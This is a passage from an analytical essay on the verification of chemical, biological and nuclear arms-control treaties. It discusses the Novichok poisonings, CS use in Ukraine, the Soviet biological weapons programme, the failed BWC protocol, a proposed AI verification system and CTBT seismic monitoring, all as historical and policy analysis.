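In March 2018 a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed, poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, later died from it. Britain blamed Russian operatives, but Russia denied involvement. Less than six months before the attack, Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision.

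Britain also holds Russia responsible for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok-type agent in 2020, and says Russia "highly likely" killed him in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin. Russia denies this as well.

If Britain is right, destroying a declared arsenal did not remove the ability to kill with a banned poison. Nobody expected it to, since a laboratory can make enough for a murder and no realistic number of inspections would find it. After the attacks, the convention's laboratories could confirm which poison the victims had been exposed to, but not who had used it.

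The responses were mostly diplomatic. After Salisbury, Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. The attack also strengthened the case for the June 2018 decision to let the OPCW name perpetrators in Syria. In 2026, OPCW members agreed to improve their laboratories' ability to identify toxins, which should help with cases like Navalny's second poisoning.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

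The allegations about Ukraine mostly concern CS, a tear gas that the convention allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine says that Russian troops use it to force soldiers out of trenches and buildings and then attack them. That explains why the ban covers a gas that seldom kills by itself. Ilchmann and Revill (2014), in *Chemical and Biological Weapons in the ‘New Wars’*, warned of a "creeping legitimization" of such weapons, and noted that the convention's members had again failed in 2013 to clarify the rules on riot control and law enforcement.

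The evidence that CS, a riot control agent, has been used in Ukraine has become stronger in stages. In May 2024 the OPCW called the allegations from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. By then the US government had accused Russia of using not only CS but also chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent. In November the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW (2025) reported that on a second visit its team found CS in every grenade it examined from two Ukrainian positions.

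Chemistry World's headline overstates the first report's findings. Neither visit established who had used the grenades. The secretariat said its mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

Ukraine itself investigated one attack, of 20 September 2024, and sent the result to all OPCW members in November 2026. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that, according to the investigators, shows a drone dropping the grenade used in the attack. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that the investigators also traced grenades of that kind from a state-owned Russian factory through a military arsenal to units at the front.

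Ukraine reached this conclusion, not the OPCW, although OPCW experts helped and confirmed that the procedures met the organisation's standards. Good evidence of one attack does not verify Ukraine's count of more than 14,000 incidents. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, in The Straits Times, reports that 34 countries and the EU have called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators itself.

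### What did verification add to the stigma?

The clearest gain from inspections is the elimination of stocks. A government without chemical weapons has to rebuild its programme before it can use them on a large scale, which takes time and money and involves people who may reveal it. In the compliance condition, this lowers g, the gain from cheating. Stigma alone had not eliminated stocks. Governments that condemned gas still kept large arsenals of it for most of the twentieth century. Supervised destruction let the United States and Russia give up their arsenals while watching each other do the same. The end of the Cold War also helped, because it had made the weapons less useful to both.

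Attribution has been authoritative but slow, and delay weakens deterrence. Suppose that every violation is eventually exposed but the only penalty is disgrace, because the other members will not abandon the convention over one violator. With the values used earlier (δ = 0.9, S = 10 and k = 0.3), disgrace after one year deters any violation worth less than 9.3. After three years, the delay for Ltamenah, the figure falls to about 7.6. After nine years, the delay for Kafr Zeita, it is about 4.2. A commander in the middle of a war probably discounts the future more steeply than these values assume.

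Late findings may still be useful in court. The OPCW passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares cases against people suspected of the worst crimes in Syria, and some of those suspects no longer have a government to protect them.

Denying chemical attacks has also become harder and more damaging, though not enough to stop a determined government. Assad's diplomats had to argue against laboratory results and named aircraft, and they lost their vote in the organisation. Russia has failed four times in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді*. The EU has extended its chemical weapons sanctions regime to 2031. These penalties are small compared with what Assad and Russia had at stake in their wars.

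The procedure also depends on members paying for it. In October 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new head, warned that late contributions, especially from the United States, might force the organization to cut core activities, including its deployments to Syria.

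## Did the Biological Weapons Convention restrain anyone?

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972 without providing for inspectors, and it took effect in 1975. During those three years the Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, was already expanding what became the largest biological weapons programme ever known.

### Why the treaty has no inspectors

In the early 1960s Matthew Meselson, a young Harvard biochemist advising the US government on arms control, visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the army had produced anthrax for weapons. When he asked why, his guide answered that anthrax was a lot cheaper than nuclear weapons. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, write that this answer convinced Meselson the programme was a mistake, because a rich nuclear power had no interest in showing poorer countries how to kill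 cheaply. He later made this argument to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague, who took it to President Nixon. Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969.

Nixon also thought biological weapons added little. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germs as a deterrent. Cross and Klotz find that the other major powers held the same view, and argue that this cleared the way for the treaty.

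If biological weapons were useless to everyone, states would lose nothing by giving them up, and a ban would need few checks. But if they offered weak states a substitute for nuclear weapons, some of those states would be tempted to cheat. Western governments relied mainly on the argument that biological weapons were useless when they accepted a treaty without inspectors.

Britain wrote the first draft of the Biological Weapons Convention and never expected anyone to verify compliance fully. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes a British minister who told negotiators in 1968 that "no verification is possible" in the usual sense of the term. Inspectors can compare the uranium at a plant with its records, but living organisms multiply, so counting what a laboratory holds reveals little about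 what it could hold later. Most of the equipment also has both civilian and military uses.

The British draft of 1969 included some substitutes for verification. For example, the UN secretary-general would have investigated alleged attacks and reported to the Security Council. The superpowers weakened these provisions, and under the final text complaints go straight to the Security Council, where both had a veto. American officials doubted that Moscow would accept inspectors on its territory, since it had refused them in earlier talks. James Leonard, the chief US negotiator, called the convention a "gentleman's agreement".

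### What the treaty bans and how a state can complain

Article I of the BWC defines what is banned by its purpose. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, nor weapons and equipment for using them. Article II requires parties to destroy any they already have or divert them to peaceful uses. The text does not mention research, and a country may study dangerous organisms to defend itself against them, so an accuser has to show what the work is for as well as what is in the laboratory. The text also omits use, because the Geneva Protocol had already banned it, but in 1996 the parties agreed that the BWC bans it too.

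A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it under Article V, and since 1980 any party has been able to call a meeting of all parties. Under Article VI it can complain to the Security Council, though any permanent member can veto an investigation.

Cuba was the first to call a consultative meeting under the convention, in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading an insect that had ravaged its potato crop. UNIDIR reports that both countries were satisfied with how the meeting went, although it reached no verdict on the charge. In 2022 Russia called a consultative meeting over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and also asked the Security Council for an inquiry. The meeting ended without agreement, and the Council rejected the request in November, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Neither country's complaint led to an independent finding of fact.

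Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged annual declarations about their biodefence work, high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and, in later versions, past weapons programmes. Nobody checks these declarations, and many states do not send them. The US State Department (2025) counted more than 110 declarations and 186 parties to the treaty in 2024.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before it signed the BWC. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how it then added a second network, Biopreparat, to the defence ministry's own laboratories. Biopreparat was founded in the early 1970s and presented itself as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. It did some civilian work, which helped to disguise its weapons work. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce run to about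 60,000 people, across dozens of institutes and plants. According to UNIDIR, the programme included large field trials, industrial production, delivery systems and troop training.

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The Soviet authorities blamed infected meat that had escaped inspection. The United States and Britain suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and Washington raised the matter at the BWC's first review conference in 1980. The two superpowers also discussed it privately, in what one historian called a "dialogue of the deaf". No one took the case to the Security Council, probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation.

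The cover story survived for more than a decade, partly because it was plausible. People do catch anthrax from infected meat, and KGB officers had removed hospital records that might have contradicted the official account. Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation credible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, and the team published its results in *Science* in 1994. At least 66 people had died. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled anthrax spores.

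The accident raised suspicions within a year, but conclusive public evidence came only after the government responsible was no longer in power. In the meantime, the programme continued and grew.

Western intelligence learned the true size of the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. On 14 May 1990 the American and British governments confronted Moscow in private. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a letter about the programme. The letter is among the papers that the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev kept, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California. It shows that Gorbachev had a written account of the weapons work while his government was still denying it.

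American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They left convinced that they had seen parts of an offensive programme, but their hosts denied it. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme and ordered an end to it. A month later he said in an interview that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak.

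In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other visit non-military sites at short notice, and military sites on terms to be settled later. The non-military visits stopped after three rounds, and the governments never settled the terms for visiting military laboratories, which had been at the centre of the Soviet programme. An insider quoted by UNIDIR says the agreement "failed dramatically", though it did help to obtain Yeltsin's private admission and a Russian declaration that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. The US State Department calls Russia's later declarations incomplete and misleading, and says Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme.

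### Why did Moscow cheat?

One explanation is that Soviet officials thought the United States was cheating too. They found it hard to believe that a rival would give up such a large programme voluntarily and without inspection. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to suggest that American work continued in secret.

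The compliance condition shows how much damage such a belief could do. If the yearly chance of exposure was 5 per cent, a programme would have roughly even odds of staying hidden for 14 years, which fits the time from 1975 to Pasechnik's defection. With the values used earlier, the treaty would survive a temptation of up to 1.2. A government that thinks the other side is already cheating has no working agreement to lose, so L falls to zero and the limit drops to 0.75. If its officials also lose their reluctance because they think they are merely keeping up, k falls to zero and the limit drops to 0.45.

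There is reason to doubt that this belief was the main cause. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote that his superiors had always told him the Americans had a secret programme. He visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and concluded that there was no such programme. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report that there was one. Some people's budgets evidently depended on the belief.

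Leitenberg and Zilinskas give scientists a large role in the expansion of the Soviet programme. Trofim Lysenko's crank theories, backed by Stalin, had held Soviet genetics back for a generation. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the military needed modern molecular biology, and weapons money then paid for research that Soviet science could not otherwise afford. Their account explains the timing and size of the expansion better than fear of the United States, because a country with thousands of nuclear weapons hardly needed such a huge programme to retaliate.

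Moscow also had little reason to fear the consequences. The treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. When London and Washington finally had good evidence, they protested privately. Cross and Klotz suggest that they did not want to share sensitive intelligence with a large group of states. The two governments also had much else to negotiate with Gorbachev in 1990, including the future of Germany, which gave them a reason to spare the Soviet Union public disgrace.

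Russia has kept the military archives closed, so historians cannot establish how much each motive counted. I think suspicion of the United States made the programme easier to justify, but ambitious scientists and the low risk of punishment explain more of what happened. Inspections might still have helped, because they would have raised the risk of punishment for Moscow and given it evidence that the American programme had ended.

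The programme also gives reason to doubt that doctors and scientists will refuse such work. Alibek was a military physician, and thousands of biologists also took part. Pasechnik exposed a great deal when he defected, but by then the treaty had been in force for 14 years.

### Iraq and South Africa

| State | Position under the BWC | What the programme was for | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Party from 1975 | Large-scale war | Officially by Yeltsin's order in 1992; Washington says part of it continued |
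| Iraq | Signed in 1972, but became a party only in 1991 | War and deterrence | UN inspectors and defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| South Africa | Party from 1975 | Assassination and covert operations | The government wound it down by 1993 |

Iraq built most of its biological arsenal when it had signed the BWC but not ratified it, so it had not fully accepted the treaty's obligations. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It did not use them, most likely because it feared American or Israeli retaliation. The ceasefire terms required it to join the BWC and admit UN inspectors with far greater powers than any arms-control treaty had given inspectors.

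For four years Iraq maintained that it had never had an offensive biological programme. Inspectors grew suspicious because Iraq had imported more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons. The inspectors' accounting had therefore exposed part of the programme before the defection. They could do this only because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, conditions that a treaty cannot create.

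South Africa is a better test of whether states give up only useless weapons. Its defence scientists considered biological weapons in the 1970s and advised against them. One of the scientists, Jean de Villiers, pointed out that sunlight and dry weather would make most agents ineffective, and wrote in 1977 that biological warfare was "of no advantage to South Africa". He made an exception for limited, secret operations.

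South Africa kept the treaty while its experts thought biological weapons useless, but broke it once the government found a use for them. After the Soweto uprising of 1976, the government looked for new ways to fight its internal opponents, and in 1981 it began a secret chemical and biological programme called Project Coast. According to Cross and Klotz, the programme supplied special forces with agents for assassinating members of the African National Congress and some members of the government's own security forces whom it distrusted. American and British officials pressed South Africa about the programme after it had effectively ended, and Nelson Mandela's government disclosed it to the other BWC parties.

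### The inspections that never came

After the Cold War, many parties wanted to give the BWC the inspections it lacked. They first asked government experts whether this was possible. The experts assessed 21 measures and concluded that no single measure could verify compliance, although some combinations could. In 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol.

According to UNIDIR, the strongest supporters of verification wanted a system modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and relevant parts of industry, and inspectors would routinely visit the declared sites. Inspectors could also investigate alleged attacks, as well as any other site at short notice if a party suspected a violation.

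Several governments held practice inspections to test these ideas. Similar trials had helped bring states closer during the chemical weapons negotiations, but this time they persuaded few doubters. By 1999 the draft ran to 310 pages, and much of it was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text in March 2001. Some delegations were ready to negotiate on it, but others, apparently including China, Iran and Pakistan, preferred to go back to the old draft.

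The United States rejected the compromise that July. It argued that the traditional arms-control approach did not suit biological weapons, and that the text would undermine American biodefence, the drug industry and export controls. The negotiations collapsed. Several states that had also resisted strong inspections then blamed Washington alone.

Cross and Klotz blame John Bolton in particular, then the under secretary of state for arms control. But the Obama administration did not support the protocol either, which suggests that the objections went beyond one official. The objections match the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal too much besides cheating. To check that a biodefence laboratory is complying with the convention, an inspector may have to learn which diseases the country cannot yet defend itself against. A visit to a drug company could expose valuable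 trade secrets.

It is harder to say whether the protocol would have worked. The visits to Biopreparat in 1991 suggest that experts can recognise a large programme but may not be able to prove it to anyone else. Better odds of exposure would still have had some value, although a small team making poison for assassinations would probably have escaped notice.

### The working group and the American AI proposal

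The parties avoided serious negotiations on verification for the next two decades. In 2022 they created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group has to report to a review conference in 2027 and has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft text by the end of August 2026, some of it only informally.

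The group works by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Russia and Iran objected to the direction of the draft in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification. Some disputes concern other subjects, such as sanctions and the right to refuse exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

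Even an agreement in December would not bring inspectors. The draft would create bodies to review new science and promote cooperation, and another working group to discuss compliance and verification.

In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States, which had rejected the protocol in 2001, would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the attention from a head of state. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to focus less on the details of the proposal and more on the political opening.

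Details have been scarce. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the parties' meetings that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting on the same day, so there was no formal debate on the idea. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that the United States had also used a UN committee to invite other countries to join the initiative.

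AI could probably help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. It would be less useful for finding a secret laboratory that publishes nothing, and false alarms would be a serious problem because violators are rare. If four of the treaty's 190 parties were cheating, a system that flagged 90 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest states would flag about 13 countries on average, of which only three or four would be guilty. Investigators could use such a list to decide where to look, but the BWC has no investigators. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the US National Defense University, adds that hostile users could adapt the same algorithms to evade the treaty and subvert the monitoring system.

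### Who stands accused now?

The US State Department judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the treaty. It has concerns about China and Iran but does not say that either has such a programme today. In Russia, the department points to construction at a defence ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad that once studied viruses for use as weapons, and to military sites that Russia has never declared. It admits that it has difficulty telling permitted from banned research in Iran.

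Renovating an old laboratory is suspicious but does not prove what happens inside. The department may have better secret evidence, which outsiders cannot assess. UNIDIR found no independently verified public reporting in 2019 that any state had an offensive programme. Russia denies the charge. China says it has never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, but the US government believes China had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s.

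Russia makes accusations of its own. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of its Security Council, claimed that the United States and NATO were violating the BWC through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he offered no documentary proof. Ukraine denies Russia's older charge that American-funded laboratories on Ukrainian territory developed components of biological weapons. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation.

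Kommersant reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, released material in June 2026 about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Such research would not in itself violate the convention, because hospitals and public health agencies study pathogens too.

A state can partly answer such charges by opening its facilities. In 2018, Georgia let foreign experts visit the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, and they saw nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. But the visit was voluntary and covered only one site. Accusations that nobody can test also weaken the stigma over time, much as repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond to a real one.

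### Did the treaty limit how many states tried?

Few states seem to have wanted biological weapons badly. Cross and Klotz cite research by Seth Carus, who found that 15 countries had known programmes between 1915 and 2015, four had probable ones and four had possible ones. Most programmes were small and short-lived, and probably no more than eight existed at any one time. Carus found that only Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa are likely to have used such weapons since the Second World War, and only in small operations.

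The number of suspected countries has also fallen. The State Department's report on 2002 and 2003 named six countries in connection with biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Cuba and Syria have since dropped off the list, leaving China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. But these lists record only what one government believes, and American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq in 2003. The department has also hardened its assessment of Russia. In 2020 it named only North Korea as having an offensive programme, but in 2021 it said Russia had one too, according to a bill in the US Congress that quotes the finding.

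Any such count probably misses some programmes, because outsiders discovered many of the known ones only after they had ended. The low numbers make it unlikely that dozens of states are cheating on a Soviet scale, but they cannot rule out a few small secret programmes.

Low military value explains much of the restraint. Disease acts slowly, is hard to control, and may spread back to the attacker's own people. Britain and the United States both reviewed the usefulness of their biological weapons and gave them up before the BWC existed, so the treaty did not cause those decisions. Cross and Klotz think most countries accept the ban because they lose nothing by doing so.

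That cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union invested heavily in biological weapons for decades, and Meselson originally worried that poor states would find them attractive. Many countries without nuclear weapons have had dangerous enemies and competent biologists. Yet nobody has tried to use a biological arsenal openly as a deterrent, the way nuclear powers use theirs. No state admits to having such weapons today, and even North Korea, which boasts about its nuclear tests, does not claim to have them.

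The best evidence that the ban has some effect is that no state openly possesses biological weapons. A government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having, and it is hard to secretly train a whole army to use one. The ban therefore reduces what a violator gains, even if nobody catches it. This removes much of the attraction for a state that wanted a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. It matters less to a government planning assassinations, which would want secrecy anyway.

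American conduct after 1990 also suggests that the treaty had some effect. By then the United States knew that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty on an enormous scale, and it could have cited this as a reason to withdraw, but it did not restart its offensive programme. Its nuclear weapons made this restraint easier, so the treaty was not the only cause. Still, the violation did not set off the arms race that would be expected if one side's cheating simply made an agreement collapse.

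In the reports from CBW Events, Guthrie credits the BWC with "a major part" in preventing the spread of biological weapons. That is plausible but hard to demonstrate, because there has been no comparable period since 1975 in which states were free to build them. In the best-documented violations, the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing, and Iraq and South Africa began or enlarged theirs. The treaty did not stop governments that had decided they wanted the weapons. It more likely reduced the number of governments that reached that decision, although the weapons' low utility probably explains more of this than the treaty does.

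This restraint could weaken if biology gives states more control over what they release. Cross and Klotz doubt that new technology will erode the norm, because states do not necessarily want to use a capability they have. UNIDIR is less confident and treats how new technology will affect incentives to comply as an open question. South Africa's change of mind supports UNIDIR's caution, because its scientists thought little of the weapons, but that did not stop the government once it had a use for them.

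## Why have nuclear tests almost stopped?

States set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, when they finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). In the three decades since, they have set off fewer than a dozen, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

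The CTBT has still not taken effect, so restraint on testing depends largely on voluntary promises. The ban covers both large tests, which other states would almost certainly notice, and very small ones, which they could miss.

### The moratorium of 1958–61

In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests alarmed people far from the test sites, and many wanted the tests to end. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of monitoring posts could identify underground explosions down to about five kilotons, equal to 5,000 tonnes of TNT. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. New American measurements soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought.

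No inspectors monitored the pause, and the United States did not fully observe it. American scientists feared that an accident might cause a nuclear explosion in one of their warheads, so President Eisenhower approved some very small underground tests near Los Alamos to investigate. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, testing underground kept radioactive debris, then the main evidence of a test, out of the air. The Soviet Union found out anyway and protested.

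Better instruments could not have saved the moratorium, because the Soviet leaders ended it openly. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower had announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but would give notice first. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and exploded a bomb within days. The United States resumed in September. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons.

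### Three inspections or seven?

By early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government saw each visit as an opportunity for spying. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert.

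A rough calculation shows why the difference between three and seven inspections a year might have mattered little. Suppose that instrument readings could not explain 50 tremors a year and that one of these was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent of the time with seven. With either quota, their chances would have depended mostly on how well other evidence told them where to go.

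The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty wording, and gave up on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where debris and noise would reveal a violation. Underground tests remained lawful, so testing moved underground and continued for decades. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it probably also weakened public pressure for a complete ban, since most people never noticed an underground test.

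### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Such explosions were easy to detect, but it was hard to prove that one had exceeded the limit. Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the US Senate still hadn't approved the treaty in the 1980s because of arguments over Soviet cheating.

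Geology was part of the difficulty. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of the tremor, and as a rule of thumb a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by about 0.75. Hard, cold rock carries the waves better than hot rock. If the same explosion registers 0.3 units higher at one test site than at another, an analyst who overlooks the difference will overestimate yields at the first site by a factor of 2.5, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons will look like one of about 375. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried waves better than the rock under Nevada, so some apparent violations may have been false alarms.

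In 1988 American and Soviet teams each measured an explosion at the other's test site, using instruments close to the blast. The treaty took effect in 1990. By then each country had carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign-policy institute. The dispute supports Schelling's point that a limit of degree is harder to keep than a limit of kind. A test of 160 kilotons looks much like one of 140, whereas any nuclear explosion violates a complete ban.

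### How monitors recognise a nuclear test

Technical work on a complete ban started long before governments were ready to sign one. In 1976, seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries began working together in the Group of Scientific Experts on ways to pool and analyse seismic records. Daley notes that the group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the CTBT's verification system later adopted. Seismic records reveal explosions but little else about a country's forces, which may be why rival governments let their scientists share them. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that states can accept this kind of monitoring most easily.

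The CTBT's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, now runs the resulting network. In February 2026 its head, Floyd (2026), reported that 307 of a planned 337 facilities were certified and operating. They use four technologies:

- Seismic stations record waves in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake usually occurs when blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce strong compression waves and weaker sideways ones. Depth is another clue, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can drill.
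- Hydroacoustic stations listen for underwater explosions, which can be heard across whole oceans.
- Infrasound stations measure changes in air pressure too slow for human hearing, such as those from an explosion in the atmosphere.
- Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases.

Only radioactive traces can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station, and an underground test may leak very little. A Canadian station picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, but no station found any after its 2009 test. Analysts were still confident that the 2009 explosion was nuclear, because the tremor was strong and North Korea had announced the test.

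The designers wanted a network that could detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, and it can now detect explosions about half that size. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said that 500 tonnes is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima explosion and that the network had detected all six North Korean tests. The network's data can also help clear a country suspected of testing. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw reports that Floyd has used the data to reject social media claims that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret tests.

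| Yield in TNT | Example | What the international network can do |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Laboratory experiments that the treaty allows, and the smallest explosions it bans | Cannot tell them apart |
| About 10 tonnes | The US estimate for a disputed event in China in 2020, if nothing muffled it | May record a tremor but cannot establish the cause |
| About 500 tonnes | The network's present threshold | Can detect it anywhere in the world |
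| 15,000 tonnes | The Hiroshima bomb | Detects it easily |
| 150,000 tonnes | The limit agreed in 1974 | Detects it easily; the exact yield is harder to establish |

### Why very small tests remain uncertain

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in a 2026 speech, *The CTBT at 30*, that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand this to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty still allows "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of such a reaction. Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026 that the monitoring network would become more sensitive but could never detect explosions with yields close to zero, because it wasn't designed to.

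A weak signal may reach only one or two stations, and mines, chemical explosives and small earthquakes also produce weak signals. Satellites can photograph new tunnels and buildings at a test site, but SWP notes that similar work is visible at the American, Russian and Chinese sites, and lawful experiments need tunnels too.

A state could also try to muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. A 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, estimated that this could reduce the apparent yield in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40. The report added that the tester could not be sure of the reduction in advance, so a signal meant to be small might turn out large. Daley describes how both sides in the American debate used this uncertainty,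 with opponents of a ban stressing the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and supporters stressing how hard the deception would be to carry out.

On-site inspectors could settle some of these cases by looking for radioactive gas and disturbed ground. Under the treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve a visit. That makes an inspection harder to obtain than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it. But no state can request a CTBT inspection until the treaty is in force.

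In the meantime, the organisation can only practise inspections. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took some 150 tonnes of equipment to the Namibian desert in October and November 2026 to investigate an imaginary test. Colleagues had planted evidence for them to find. Russian experts took part in the exercise.

### The Senate vote of 1999

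President Clinton signed the CTBT in 1996, but the US Senate, where approval required a two-thirds majority, voted 51 to 48 against it in October 1999. Opponents' objections included that verification in Russia and China would be limited and that American warheads might become unsafe or unreliable without tests.

Spring (1999) set out the opponents' case in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation a few days before the vote. He argued that monitors could not reliably detect low-yield underground tests, and that earlier US administrations had therefore sought a treaty allowing explosions below some threshold. Newspapers had just reported speculation that Russia had carried out a secret test on 8 September, which American intelligence could neither confirm nor rule out. Spring wrote that even a proven violation would go unpunished, because Russia and China could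 veto any action in the UN Security Council.

Spring was right that monitors could not fully verify a ban at very low yields, and they still cannot. A threshold would have made the treaty easier to verify, but might have revived the quarrels over estimated yields. The negotiators preferred a clear limit, even though others could not fully check compliance with it.

So far, the evidence is against his prediction that the United States could not keep a safe and reliable arsenal without testing. The Clinton administration had promised to withdraw from the test-ban treaty if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a critical weapon. According to SWP, the head of US Strategic Command and the directors of three weapons laboratories have reviewed the arsenal every year since 2003, and a finding that the programme was inadequate would lead to new tests, but no tests have followed.

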